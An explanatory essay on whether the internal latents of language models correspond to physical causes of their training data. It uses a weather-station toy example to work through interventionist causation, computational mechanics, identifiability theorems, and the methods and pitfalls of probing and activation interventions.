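# Do the world models inside language models correspond to the physical causes of their data?

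## What would it mean for a latent to match a physical cause?

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue sequences, usually of text. Training adjusts the network to improve its predictions, and the network forms internal quantities that help it predict, without anyone programming in facts about weather or chemistry. Some of these quantities track things that the input never states outright, and researchers disagree about what they correspond to. A quantity might match a physical cause of the data, so that it has the same role in the network as the cause has in the world. Or it might only summarize whatever in past data helps predict future data. Both kinds of quantity could produce the same forecasts, so we can't tell them apart from the forecasts alone.

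### From tokens to latents

A program first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments, and the model takes these as input. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might be split into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". After each token, the model outputs a probability for every token that could follow, and training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, in the direction that lowers the penalty.

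Text is partly unpredictable, so the average penalty has a minimum above zero. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, identifies this minimum as the uncertainty about the next token that remains when the whole past is known. A model reaches it by outputting the right probabilities. The penalty depends only on those probabilities, not on how the network computes them.

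A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to forecast. They change with every input, while the parameters are fixed after training. Most language models today are transformers, and the transformer activations that researchers study most often are in the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel between the layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the residual stream at any point is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Some parts of the layers move information from one position in the text to another, so a token's vector comes to reflect the tokens before it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have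 tens of thousands in a large one. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns it into scores for the possible next tokens.

A latent is a variable that the activations encode but the input does not give directly. Alec Radford and colleagues found a famous example in 2017. They had trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, but one of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased (recounted in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*).

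A latent need not sit in one place. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Similarly, Hong proves that multiplying a latent by any invertible matrix G and compensating with the inverse of G in the unembedding leaves every predicted probability the same. So nothing in training makes a latent's values equal those of a quantity in the world. At most, we can ask for a mapping from the latent's values to the quantity's values.

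### The needle and the storm

Suppose the keeper of a weather station writes two tokens in a log each day. The first is LOW or HIGH, for the reading of a barometer needle, and the second is STORM or CALM, for the weather that followed. Air pressure itself never appears in the log. The pressure is low on a quarter of days, independently from one day to the next. Storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. The needle sometimes sticks, so it agrees with the pressure on 90% of days, whether the pressure is low or not. The needle still predicts storms rather well, since a storm follows on 62.5% of the days when it reads LOW and 12.5% of the days when it reads HIGH.

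The data-generating process is whatever produced those entries: the air, the instrument, the keeper's habits. Li and colleagues separate the world from the data by an observation function, which takes the state of the world and returns what ends up in the record. At the weather station this function drops the pressure and keeps a needle reading and a word about the sky. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) has a similar set-up, with an unknown process g that turns hidden variables such as position, velocity and lighting into observations, and a network that ideally undoes g. Since some symmetries make perfect recovery impossible, the aim there is recovery up to a linear transformation. (Statisticians also call such hidden variables of the world "latent variables". Here a latent is always something inside the model.)

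The hidden Markov model is a common way to describe such a process for sequences, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use it to generate the training data in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. It has a set of hidden states and, for each token, a table giving the probability that the process, when in state i, emits that token and moves to state j. The weather station's hidden states would be low and high pressure. Shai and colleagues distinguish learning how a process works from inferring its current state. A forecaster who uses the pressure has to learn that low pressure brings storms and also judge how likely it is that the pressure is low today. In a trained network, the general rule has to be in the parameters. These no longer change, so a running estimate of today's pressure can only be in the activations.

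Whether the pressure causes the storms is a further question, and the most useful account of it for present purposes is the interventionist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this account through the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, and uses a barometer as one of its own cases. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X from outside, in the right way, would change Y. Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x, cuts X loose from whatever normally determines it and leaves every other mechanism as it was. Seeing a value and setting it then come apart:

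| What happens at the weather station | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (average over all days) | 27.5% |
| The keeper sees the needle at LOW | 62.5% |
| The keeper pushes the needle to LOW: do(needle = LOW) | 27.5% |
| Something sets the pressure to low: do(pressure = low) | 80% |

Air pressure is a cause of storms because changing it would change the weather. Moving a barometer's needle would not, so the needle isn't a cause, however well it predicts storms.

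"In the right way" needs spelling out, because a careless experimenter could push the needle and still find it correlated with storms. Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the needle with respect to storms are as follows:

- The keeper's hand alone must fix where the needle points.
- The hand must not influence storms by any route that bypasses the needle. (A drug trial breaks the equivalent rule if patients recover because somebody gave them a pill, whatever was in it.)
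- Nothing that influences storms by another route may also move the hand. A keeper who checks the true pressure first and sets the needle to suit has broken this one.
- The hand must leave the other causes of storms at the values they had.

The change doesn't have to be made by a person. A cat knocking the needle works as well as a keeper moving it, but a gale shaking it does not, because whatever caused the gale may also cause the storm. The change also doesn't have to be possible in practice. No one can set the air pressure over a region or move the moon to see what happens to the tides, but causal claims about air pressure and the moon still hold.

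Woodward always defines an intervention on one variable with respect to a second, so a variable can be a cause of one part of the data and not another. A physical cause of some data is a real variable that, if changed from outside, would change the data. By that definition, the needle is a cause of the needle entries, which make up half the log, but not of the storm entries. When someone claims that a latent matches "the cause of the data", it is fair to ask which part of the data they mean.

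The log alone isn't enough to tell what causes the storms. Imagine that air pressure played no role, and that the needle dropped at random on 30% of days and itself caused storms, with a 62.5% chance of a storm when it was down and 12.5% when it was up. Every sequence of tokens in the keeper's log would be exactly as probable as before, but pushing the needle would change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with two systems of linear equations that imply the same correlations among all the measured variables but different effects of an intervention.

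### What "has a world model" can mean

People who say that a language model has a world model may mean that one of its latents carries predictive information, that the latent matches the structure of the process behind the data, or that the latent is about that process. The term "world model" doesn't distinguish these claims, and people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

Predictive information is the least demanding kind of match. A latent carries it if knowing the latent's value improves forecasts of the coming data. Any such latent also carries information about the cause, whether or not it otherwise resembles the cause. At the weather station, earlier entries bear on today's storm only through today's pressure. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then implies that a latent computed from the log carries at least as much information about the pressure as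 about the storm. So if a researcher trains a probe (a small model that predicts a chosen variable from the activations) and recovers some information about the pressure, they have learnt little more than that the model forecasts storms.

A structural match requires a mapping under which the latent's states and changes mirror those of the process. In a variant of the example, pressure lingers from day to day and its direction matters. Falling pressure and recovering pressure might then give the same chance of a storm tomorrow but very different chances for the day after. A latent that encodes only tomorrow's chance takes the same value in both cases, so it is informative but merges two distinct weather conditions. Next-token training does not rule this out. Hong calls a statistic of the past sufficient if it determines the probabilities of the next token, and notes that sufficiency for several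 tokens ahead is a stronger requirement. The merger need not worsen a transformer's predictions, because the older entries remain in its input and it can work out the difference a day later.

Li and colleagues offer a definition that falls between these two claims. They start from a simplified picture of the world, such as a robot's position on a floor plan, and require two ways of getting that picture to agree. One simplifies the world directly. The other observes the world, runs the network part of the way, and reads the picture off the activations with a simple function. The picture must not already be readily available in the input or follow trivially from the output. For a world model to count as "causal", the picture must also affect the network's output. "Causal" here refers to causes inside the network, which researchers test by changing activations. It does not settle whether the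 thing pictured causes anything in the world. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only states, and they leave the question of how the world changes when someone acts on it to future work.

Even a perfect structural match would not make a latent *about* the air pressure. Suppose a chemical plant keeps a log of a gauge and of leaks, with the same two pairs of tokens and, by chance, the same statistics as the weather log. Tank pressure plays the same role in this log as air pressure does in the weather log, so a latent that mirrors air pressure mirrors tank pressure equally well. But it would be odd to say that a model trained on the weather log has a latent about a tank. Williams makes the general complaint that structural correspondences are too easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in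 a distant galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Something, usually called grounding, has to single out one of the many things a latent mirrors as the one it is about, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

Mistakes also show the gap, because a latent can be wrong about the air pressure only if it is about the air pressure. On a day when the needle sticks at LOW under high pressure, the model's 62.5% forecast of a storm is still exactly right as a summary of the log. But if the latent behind that forecast is about the air pressure and puts it as low, the latent is wrong.

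### The claim and the denial

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality that led to ..." that token. He granted that the model learns statistics, but argued that compressing them requires understanding what in the world creates them. For text, this would include the people who wrote it, and he expected a good enough predictor to deduce their thoughts and feelings. Shai and colleagues quote the remark as an intuition that is "natural, but not formal", which seems fair. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", though he did not present this as a retraction.

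Some sceptics answer that a model learns only surface statistics. Kenneth Li, who does not share this view, summarised it in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* as the claim that these models memorise a long list of correlations, with no causal model of the process behind the sequence. On this reading, the sceptics deny structural match, and experiments can provide evidence against them. Other sceptics question aboutness. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) allows that a world model may be arbitrarily sophisticated, but holds that its significance would still depend entirely on human interpretation. No finding about the geometry of activations could count against that position, because it already accepts that the model may have that geometry.

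*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the natural language processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement may come from people answering different questions.

On the original weather log, where days are independent, Sutskever's claim is false. A model can reach the lowest possible penalty by storing three numbers: a 30% chance that the needle entry is LOW, a 62.5% chance of a storm after LOW and a 12.5% chance of one after HIGH. Nothing in it has to stand for the pressure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make a similar point with a tic-tac-toe program that finds every next position in a lookup table. Its predictions are perfect, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. Sutskever's remark about compression suggests a reply. No table could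 hold a continuation for every paragraph that somebody might write, so a network of limited size has to find something more compact, and the most compact account of the data may be an account of what produced them. Even for the weather log, those three numbers are no longer enough once the pressure lingers from day to day, because earlier entries then help predict the next one. We can partly work out with mathematics whether what the model adds has to include anything like the pressure.

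## Does accurate prediction require recovering what produced the data?

In general, accurate prediction does not require recovering what produced the data, since two incompatible accounts of what causes storms both fit the weather station's log. A simplified log shows how much accounts can differ and still fit the data, and what a good predictor must contain.

### Three worlds behind one log

Suppose the keeper now writes every entry as 0 or 1. A is the needle (1 for low) and B is the weather (1 for a storm). Each is 1 on half of days, the two agree on 80% of days, and one day has no bearing on the next. At least three worlds would produce this log:

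- The needle causes storms. A is a fair coin toss, and B copies it with probability 0.8.
- Storms move the needle. B is a fair coin toss, and A copies it with probability 0.8, though the keeper still writes A first.
- A hidden condition C causes both. C is a fair coin toss, and A and B each copy it independently with probability 0.887.

Two copies of C agree when both are right or both are wrong. For them to agree 80% of the time, the copying probability p must satisfy p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, which gives p ≈ 0.887.

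In each world, A and B are both 1 on 40% of days and both 0 on another 40%, and each way of disagreeing takes up 10%. The best possible forecaster therefore pays the same average penalty everywhere: 0.693 for the needle entry, which is a coin toss, and 0.500 for the storm entry. More data would not help, and neither would a bigger network. Statisticians call such worlds observationally equivalent. They come apart only when somebody sets a variable from outside:

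| | Needle causes storms | Storms move the needle | C causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a storm when the keeper reads A = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a storm after do(A = 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the needle reads 1 after do(B = 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Pushing the needle would show whether it causes storms. If it doesn't, someone would have to make a storm and watch the needle to find out whether storms move it or C causes both the storms and the needle's movement.

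Sutskever's point about compression doesn't settle which explanation is right. "Needle causes storms" and "storms move the needle" can each be described with one number, 0.8. Adding C makes the description longer even in the world where C is real, so choosing the shortest description would give the wrong answer there.

### What a predictor has to keep

Some distinctions between pasts do matter for prediction, and a theory called computational mechanics works out which. *Tools for network dynamics* traces the approach to a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, gave it its main theorems. They start from the set of all possible pasts and sort them by what they imply about the future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if

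P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for every future, of any length.

The stripped-down log has three causal states: the day has just ended, the needle has just read 1, or the needle has just read 0. There are only three because a reader always knows whether the needle or the weather comes next, and entries from earlier days don't affect the prediction. These states, the probability of each next entry, and the state each entry leads to together make up an ε-machine.

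Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict as well as the whole past does, and that any other set of states that predicts equally well is more complex. They measure complexity by the entropy of the states, roughly how many bits of memory they take up. The entropy here is 1.5 bits, because the log is at the end of a day half the time and in each of the needle states a quarter of the time.

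No way of sorting pasts can predict as well as the causal states while storing less information. If another sorting merges two causal states, its forecast for the merged group averages two different forecasts, so it predicts worse. A sorting that predicts perfectly can split causal states, for example by also recording yesterday's weather, but it can't merge them. One can then always work out the causal state from the state in that sorting, so it stores at least as much information. The proof concerns futures of every length, not just the next entry. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the process has discrete values and unchanging statistics, and that its exact probabilities are known.

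The theorem partly supports Sutskever for the version of the original log in which the pressure lingers from day to day, because the past then affects the future only through today's pressure. A reader of the log who puts the chance of low pressure at q should expect the needle to read LOW with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Different values of q give different forecasts, and equal values give equal forecasts for the whole future. So at the start of a day the causal states correspond exactly to the possible values of q, and a minimal predictor has to track q or something equivalent, which is much more than a list of surface correlations. But q is an observer's probability rather than the pressure itself, and the log doesn't determine what q is a probability of.

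### Why causal states need not be causes

Shalizi and Crutchfield write that the ε-machine reflects the causal structure of the process, and *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls it the process's "effective theory". These descriptions can suggest a stronger claim, but Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their work "only in an extremely weak sense". They take this sense from David Hume, who held that one kind of event causes another if the other always follows it. They replace "always" with a fixed set of probabilities. By this standard, a needle reading can count as a cause of a storm, because storms follow it at a steady rate.

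The stripped-down log has the same three causal states in all three worlds, so those states can't be used to tell which world produced it. In the world where C causes both entries, none of the causal states is C, but the state "needle has just read 1" carries information about it. In that state, the probability that C is 1 is 88.7%. If a storm follows, the probability that C was 1 rises to 98.4%. Tomorrow's C is a fresh coin toss, so the minimal predictor discards the information at that point, when the evidence about C is strongest.

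Later work sets a similar limit. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only if the system is fully observed. When part of it is hidden, they are causal only in the sense used by the economist Clive Granger, in which a cause is something that improves forecasts beyond what the other available information allows. *Software in the natural world* (2024) agrees, but calls causal states the best possible attempt to identify the causes given what is known. That seems too generous for the stripped-down log, which gives no reason to prefer the needle to C. Even full observation isn't always enough. In the world where storms move the needle, the log includes every variable, but the keeper writes them in the wrong order, so the causal states run from effect to cause.

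A transformer may not form causal states at all, since training doesn't penalize it for keeping distinctions that a minimal predictor would drop. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers form them, using processes whose hidden states they knew.

### Why independence does not pin down hidden variables

A researcher may want to recover the hidden variables themselves, not just the classes of pasts that matter for prediction. This is possible only if the variables are identifiable, meaning that the data and some stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes such as relabelling or rescaling. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a condition on training. When the training loss is as low as possible, a simple transformation must relate the learned representation to the true variables. Agreement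 between two trained networks is not enough to show this, because both could have learned the same wrong representation.

The standard setting is independent component analysis, or ICA. An unknown function mixes several independent hidden variables, and the analyst tries to recover them from the mixture alone, as when someone records a party with several microphones and wants to separate the voices. Independence is usually enough to recover the variables if the mixing is linear, but never if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. The main exception in the linear case is Gaussian (bell-curve) variables.

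In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed how to construct independent variables from almost any continuous data. Given two readings, their method replaces the first with its percentile and the second with its percentile among cases that have the same first reading. The two percentiles are independent whatever produced the readings, so finding independent variables doesn't show that they are the ones that produced the data.

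Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 about "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate tracks one factor. For any set of independent factors with a smooth distribution, infinitely many recodings have exactly the same distribution but mix all the factors into every coordinate. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* illustrates this with a spiral. Suppose pressure and humidity are independent Gaussians, measured as departures from normal in units of their typical spread, and each day is plotted as a point. The spiral rotates every point about the center by 180° times its distance from the center. A day with raised pressure and normal humidity, at (0.5, 0), turns by 90° and lands on (0, 0.5), the position of a humid day with normal pressure. A day at (1, 0) turns by 180° and lands on (−1, 0). Because the cloud of points is round and each point stays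 the same distance from the center, the overall distribution doesn't change. The new coordinates are again independent Gaussians, and either pair could have produced the same instrument readings.

### What breaks the tie

Extra information can rule the spiral out. Suppose the keeper also notes the season, and pressure varies twice as widely in winter as in summer while humidity varies as before. The winter cloud is then an ellipse, and the spiral would twist it out of shape. Write z₁ for the pressure on a given day. The logarithm of how much more probable that day's weather is in winter than in summer works out as

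(3/8)z₁² − ln 2.

Humidity cancels, and no invertible recoding of the readings can change this quantity, so the data now determine how far the pressure is from normal. A network that learns to guess the season from the readings as accurately as possible has to compute that distance.

The season here is both an auxiliary variable and a marker of a change in environment. Reizinger and colleagues describe a general method in which the hidden variables must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and a network is trained to distinguish real pairings of data and auxiliary variable from mismatched ones. If the hidden variables also depend on the auxiliary variable in certain ways, this recovers each hidden variable up to an invertible rescaling. The auxiliary variable can simply be the time of the recording, provided the data's statistics drift over time.

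Interventions help in a similar way. If somebody changes the pressure and leaves humidity alone, only one number changes in the true coordinates, while two usually change in the spiral's coordinates. But the analyst has to know, or assume, that the intervention changed only one variable. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* lists several other remedies, including labels, dependence over time, and mechanisms that each involve few variables, and concludes that identifiability is "always a joint statement" about the world and the learner.

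### Theorems for current training objectives

Reizinger and colleagues prove their main positive result for ordinary classifiers, which minimize the same penalty as language models but choose among labels instead of tokens. They assume that each class c has its own direction v_c on a sphere. Hidden points z in that class are drawn from the sphere with probability density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), where the angle brackets denote the inner product and κ sets how tightly the points cluster around v_c. A generator turns each point z into a different image x. The network turns the image into a representation f(x) and gives each class c the score β⟨w_c, f(x)⟩, where β and the vectors w_c are learned in training.

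The core of the argument is short. If classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of class c against class a as

κ⟨v_c − v_a, z⟩,

and the network's log-odds are

β⟨w_c − w_a, f(x)⟩.

A perfect classifier must make these equal for every pair of classes. If the classes point in enough different directions, f(x) must then be a linear function of z.

So a network trained to predict labels can recover variables that aren't in the labels. Reizinger and colleagues trained a network only to classify objects in real photographs from the MPI 3D benchmark. A linear readout of its representation correlated at 0.83 with the object's horizontal position, compared with 0.14 for a readout from the raw pixels. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in five hidden variables. This fell to 82.1% with twenty variables,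 and to 65.5% when the points clustered very tightly around their classes, so although recovery is guaranteed at the optimum, training may not reach it.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, deal with next-token prediction directly. They assume that discrete concepts c, such as topic or tone, generate both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), summed over all values of c.

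Once the concepts are known, the context then has no further bearing on the next token. Liu and colleagues set this expression for the data against the network's own formula for the next token's probability and derive

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b.

Here f(x) is the representation the network uses to score the next token, and the square brackets hold a list with one entry for every combination of concept values. The network therefore encodes the log probabilities of the concepts given the context, much like q for the lingering pressure, rather than the concepts themselves.

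The approximation requires several conditions. If the representation has d dimensions, there must be d + 1 tokens whose output vectors differ in linearly independent ways. Swapping one of these tokens for another must barely change the concepts a reader would infer. The text must also nearly determine the concepts.

The claim of linearity is also weaker here than it is for classifiers. With 27 yes-or-no concepts there are about 134 million combinations, and A maps a list of that length to a vector with perhaps a few thousand entries. Many different sets of probabilities will therefore produce the same activations. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to unmix the representation into probabilities for individual concepts.

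The main test on language models used 27 counterfactual pairs from earlier work, each differing in one binary concept. In models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families, the direction separating a pair lined up with a linear classifier trained for the same concept and much less with classifiers for other concepts. This result fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because any representation that kept the concepts in roughly separate directions would probably pass the test.

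The theorem also can't show that its concepts are physical causes. In the stripped-down log, C satisfies the equation for p(x, y), but so does the needle reading, because the context is just A and adds nothing about B once A is known. The storm satisfies it too, so the assumption allows all three worlds. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models "capture essential underlying generative factors", but they have shown this only for factors that their model of text already treats as generative.

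The strongest recovery result among the recent ones concerns a different kind of training. LeJEPA trains a network on pairs of related views, such as neighboring frames of a video, and never predicts a token. It pulls the representations of the two views together while keeping the representations as a whole in a standard Gaussian cloud, which stops them from collapsing to a point. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* assumes independent Gaussian hidden variables that drift between views according to

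z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between views. The theorem is that the best possible representation equals Qz, with Q a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each coordinate of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree d has correlation ρ^d between the two views. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. The Gaussian constraint fixes the total variance, so any variance in a nonlinear part lowers the agreement between the views. This also rules out the spiral, which keeps the cloud Gaussian but turns neighboring points through different angles.

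Because the representation may be a rotation of the hidden variables, no single coordinate has to match one variable. One coordinate could be pressure plus humidity and another pressure minus humidity, though a linear probe could still find each variable. The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables are independent, so it can't be used to determine which of them causes which.

The paper also proves a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. In an experiment with a simulated two-jointed robot arm, the representation recovered the joint angles well when they were sampled from a Gaussian, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95. When the angles came from an arm carrying out a learned task, the total R² never rose above 0.50. The arm and the rendering of the images were the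 same, and the joint angles caused the images in both cases, so being a cause of the data was not enough for a variable to be recovered linearly. The task data broke several assumptions at once, so we can't attribute the drop to the shape of the distribution alone.

### Which assumptions does text meet?

Text largely meets the diversity condition. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, usually far more than the representation has dimensions, and Liu and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary training almost never produces linearly dependent output vectors. All three theorems also assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which is perhaps a tolerable idealization. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* at least proves that its guarantee weakens gradually as training falls short of the optimum.

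The assumption that the data determine the hidden variables is much harder to accept. Reizinger and colleagues assume that no two hidden states produce the same output. Text constantly violates this assumption, as does the weather log when the same entries could have come from high or low pressure. Liu and colleagues drop the assumption for this reason, giving the example of a speaker's intent that never shows in the words. However, their approximation is only proven to become accurate as the ambiguity vanishes, so their guarantee still requires the text to nearly determine the hidden variables.

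Their independence assumption also broadens what counts as a concept. After the fragment "stat", the fragment "istical" is likely partly because of the letters already on the page. For the concepts to make the context irrelevant, they have to include facts like "the last token was 'stat'", along with the rhyme scheme of a poem and the wording of a half-finished quotation. Such concepts do help generate the text in a sense, but most of them are not things the text is about, such as storms and pressures.

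Text looks more promising as a source of changing environments. It comes from many periods, places and genres, and often carries a date or byline that could serve as an auxiliary variable. But the ICA results allow only the statistics of the hidden variables to change, and require the mixing function to stay fixed. In text the mixing function changes too, because a poet and a meteorologist describe the same storm differently. I know of no theorem for this case that is general enough to apply to a language model's training data.

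Text also contains reports of interventions. Suppose that on randomly chosen days the keeper writes PUSHED and sets the needle by hand. After PUSHED and a needle entry of 1, the right forecast for a storm is 0.8 if the needle causes storms and 0.5 if it doesn't, so a model now has to learn the difference to predict the log well. Scientific papers, repair manuals and recipes contain many such records, which narrow down the worlds that could have produced the text, but only for the variables that somebody changed and wrote about. You still couldn't tell from the keeper's notes whether storms move the needle or C causes both.

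Researchers also cannot fully check the assumptions from the data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* says that whether the world's hidden variables are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone". To find out whether a particular latent tracks a particular cause, researchers need to measure the cause independently or themselves build the process that produces the data.

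## How can one test what a latent stands for?

Suppose a researcher has measured the air pressure at the weather station on every day in the log, and also has a network trained on the log alone. The researcher can use a probe to look for the pressure in the network's activations, or change the activations and see how the forecasts change. Either method can appear to succeed even when nothing in the network corresponds to air pressure.

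### Reading a variable off the activations

To train a probe, the researcher runs the finished network over the log and saves its activation vector h at the same point each day, say just after the needle entry. Each vector gets a label, "low" or "high", for the measured pressure. A linear probe computes a score for each label,

scores = Ah + b,

and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b, using the same logarithmic penalty as for language models, and leaves the network alone. A nonlinear probe adds a layer: it computes W₁h, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W₂. It can detect combinations that no weighted sum captures, such as one activation being large only when another is small. The researcher then scores the probe on days that it didn't see in training.

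*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the probe's average penalty to put a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. In the original log, where days are independent, someone who knows only that the pressure is low on a quarter of days gets an average penalty of 0.562 when guessing it. A probe that reads the needle entry off the activations gets 0.277. The activations must therefore carry at least the difference, 0.285, in information about the pressure.

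Accuracy is not a suitable score when the label is a number, such as the pressure in hectopascals. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead uses one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error of probes trained on randomly shuffled targets. If a pressure probe misses by 4 hectopascals and the probes trained on shuffled targets miss by 10, it would score 0.6.

### Why a good score can mislead

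The probe may have learned to estimate the pressure itself. Activations usually preserve most of the input, so a flexible probe with enough labelled days could do this from the log entries, whether or not the network also estimates the pressure.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can do unaided. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learnt these tags, so a probe can only memorize them. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

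| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes have similar accuracy on real tags, but the large nonlinear one does nearly as well on meaningless tags. This is a good reason to start with linear probes, but not to use only them, since a network may encode some things nonlinearly. When Hewitt and Liang probed for which word each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe beat the simplest one by 92.3% to 89.0%. But its selectivity was slightly below zero, so it's hard to know whether it found extra information or just memorized more.

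A second check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang gave an untrained network ELMo's ordinary word vectors, and a linear probe on that network still got 96.3% of the tags right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It reports that a simple probe could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, even when all of BERT's weights were random. This is possible because a network with random weights still preserves information about the words in a review, and those words indicate its sentiment. The paper recommends comparing every finding with the result of the same analysis on a randomized network.

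These checks don't rule out correlates, the main worry at the weather station. Suppose the network keeps only the needle entry. A probe for the pressure will still be right on 90% of days, because the needle agrees with the pressure that often. With randomly shuffled labels, it can't do better than always answering "high", which is right 75% of the time. The probe therefore has a selectivity of 15 points, although nothing in the network distinguishes the pressure from the needle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a conclusion in a case like this.

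A better control holds the correlate fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, so a probe that detects only position would score the same as before. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. At the weather station, the equivalent control shuffles the pressure labels among days with the same needle reading. A probe that relies only on the needle would then score 90% on both the real and the shuffled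 labels.

Even a latent that passes this test may play no part in the forecasts. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, but that doesn't mean the tree uses that information. In experiments described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), Belinkov and two colleagues trained models on data where some linguistic property never varied, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to form hypotheses, and test those hypotheses by intervening on the network.

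A well-controlled probe can support the weakest of the three claims about world models, that a latent carries predictive information. If the probe still tracks the pressure in cases where the pressure's usual correlates no longer vary with it, that is also some evidence for a structural match. The probe can't show that the latent is *about* the pressure, because the researcher supplied the labels and could have labelled the tank in the chemical plant instead.

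### Changing an activation

An intervention on the model shows whether the network uses a latent. The most common kind swaps a value from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a log that ends with the needle at LOW, and save the activation vector at one layer, after the last entry.
2. Run it on a log that ends with the needle at HIGH, and note the storm forecast.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the vector at that layer with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
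4. Compare the two forecasts.

The researcher can also replace only the component of the vector h that the probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, and w · h equals a in the first run and b in the second, then adding (a − b)w/|w|² to the second run's h changes the reading from b to a and leaves the components perpendicular to w unchanged.

In the network that keeps only the needle entry, this changes the chance of a storm from 12.5% to 62.5%. Li and colleagues recount a similar test of the sentiment neuron in the network trained on Amazon reviews. The network produced negative text when the experimenters fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

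Another approach is to erase a property from the activations and measure how much worse the model does at its main task, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does. One way to erase the property is to train a linear probe for it, remove the directions the probe relies on from the activations, and repeat until no linear probe can recover the property. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover it afterwards, so the network's later layers might be able to as well.

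A change in the output can mislead if the intervention altered more than the researcher intended. Harding imagines BERT choosing between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher removes the information a probe uses to tell which nouns are singular, and BERT loses its preference for "waves". But the removal may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the verb's subject, and that could be why the preference disappeared.

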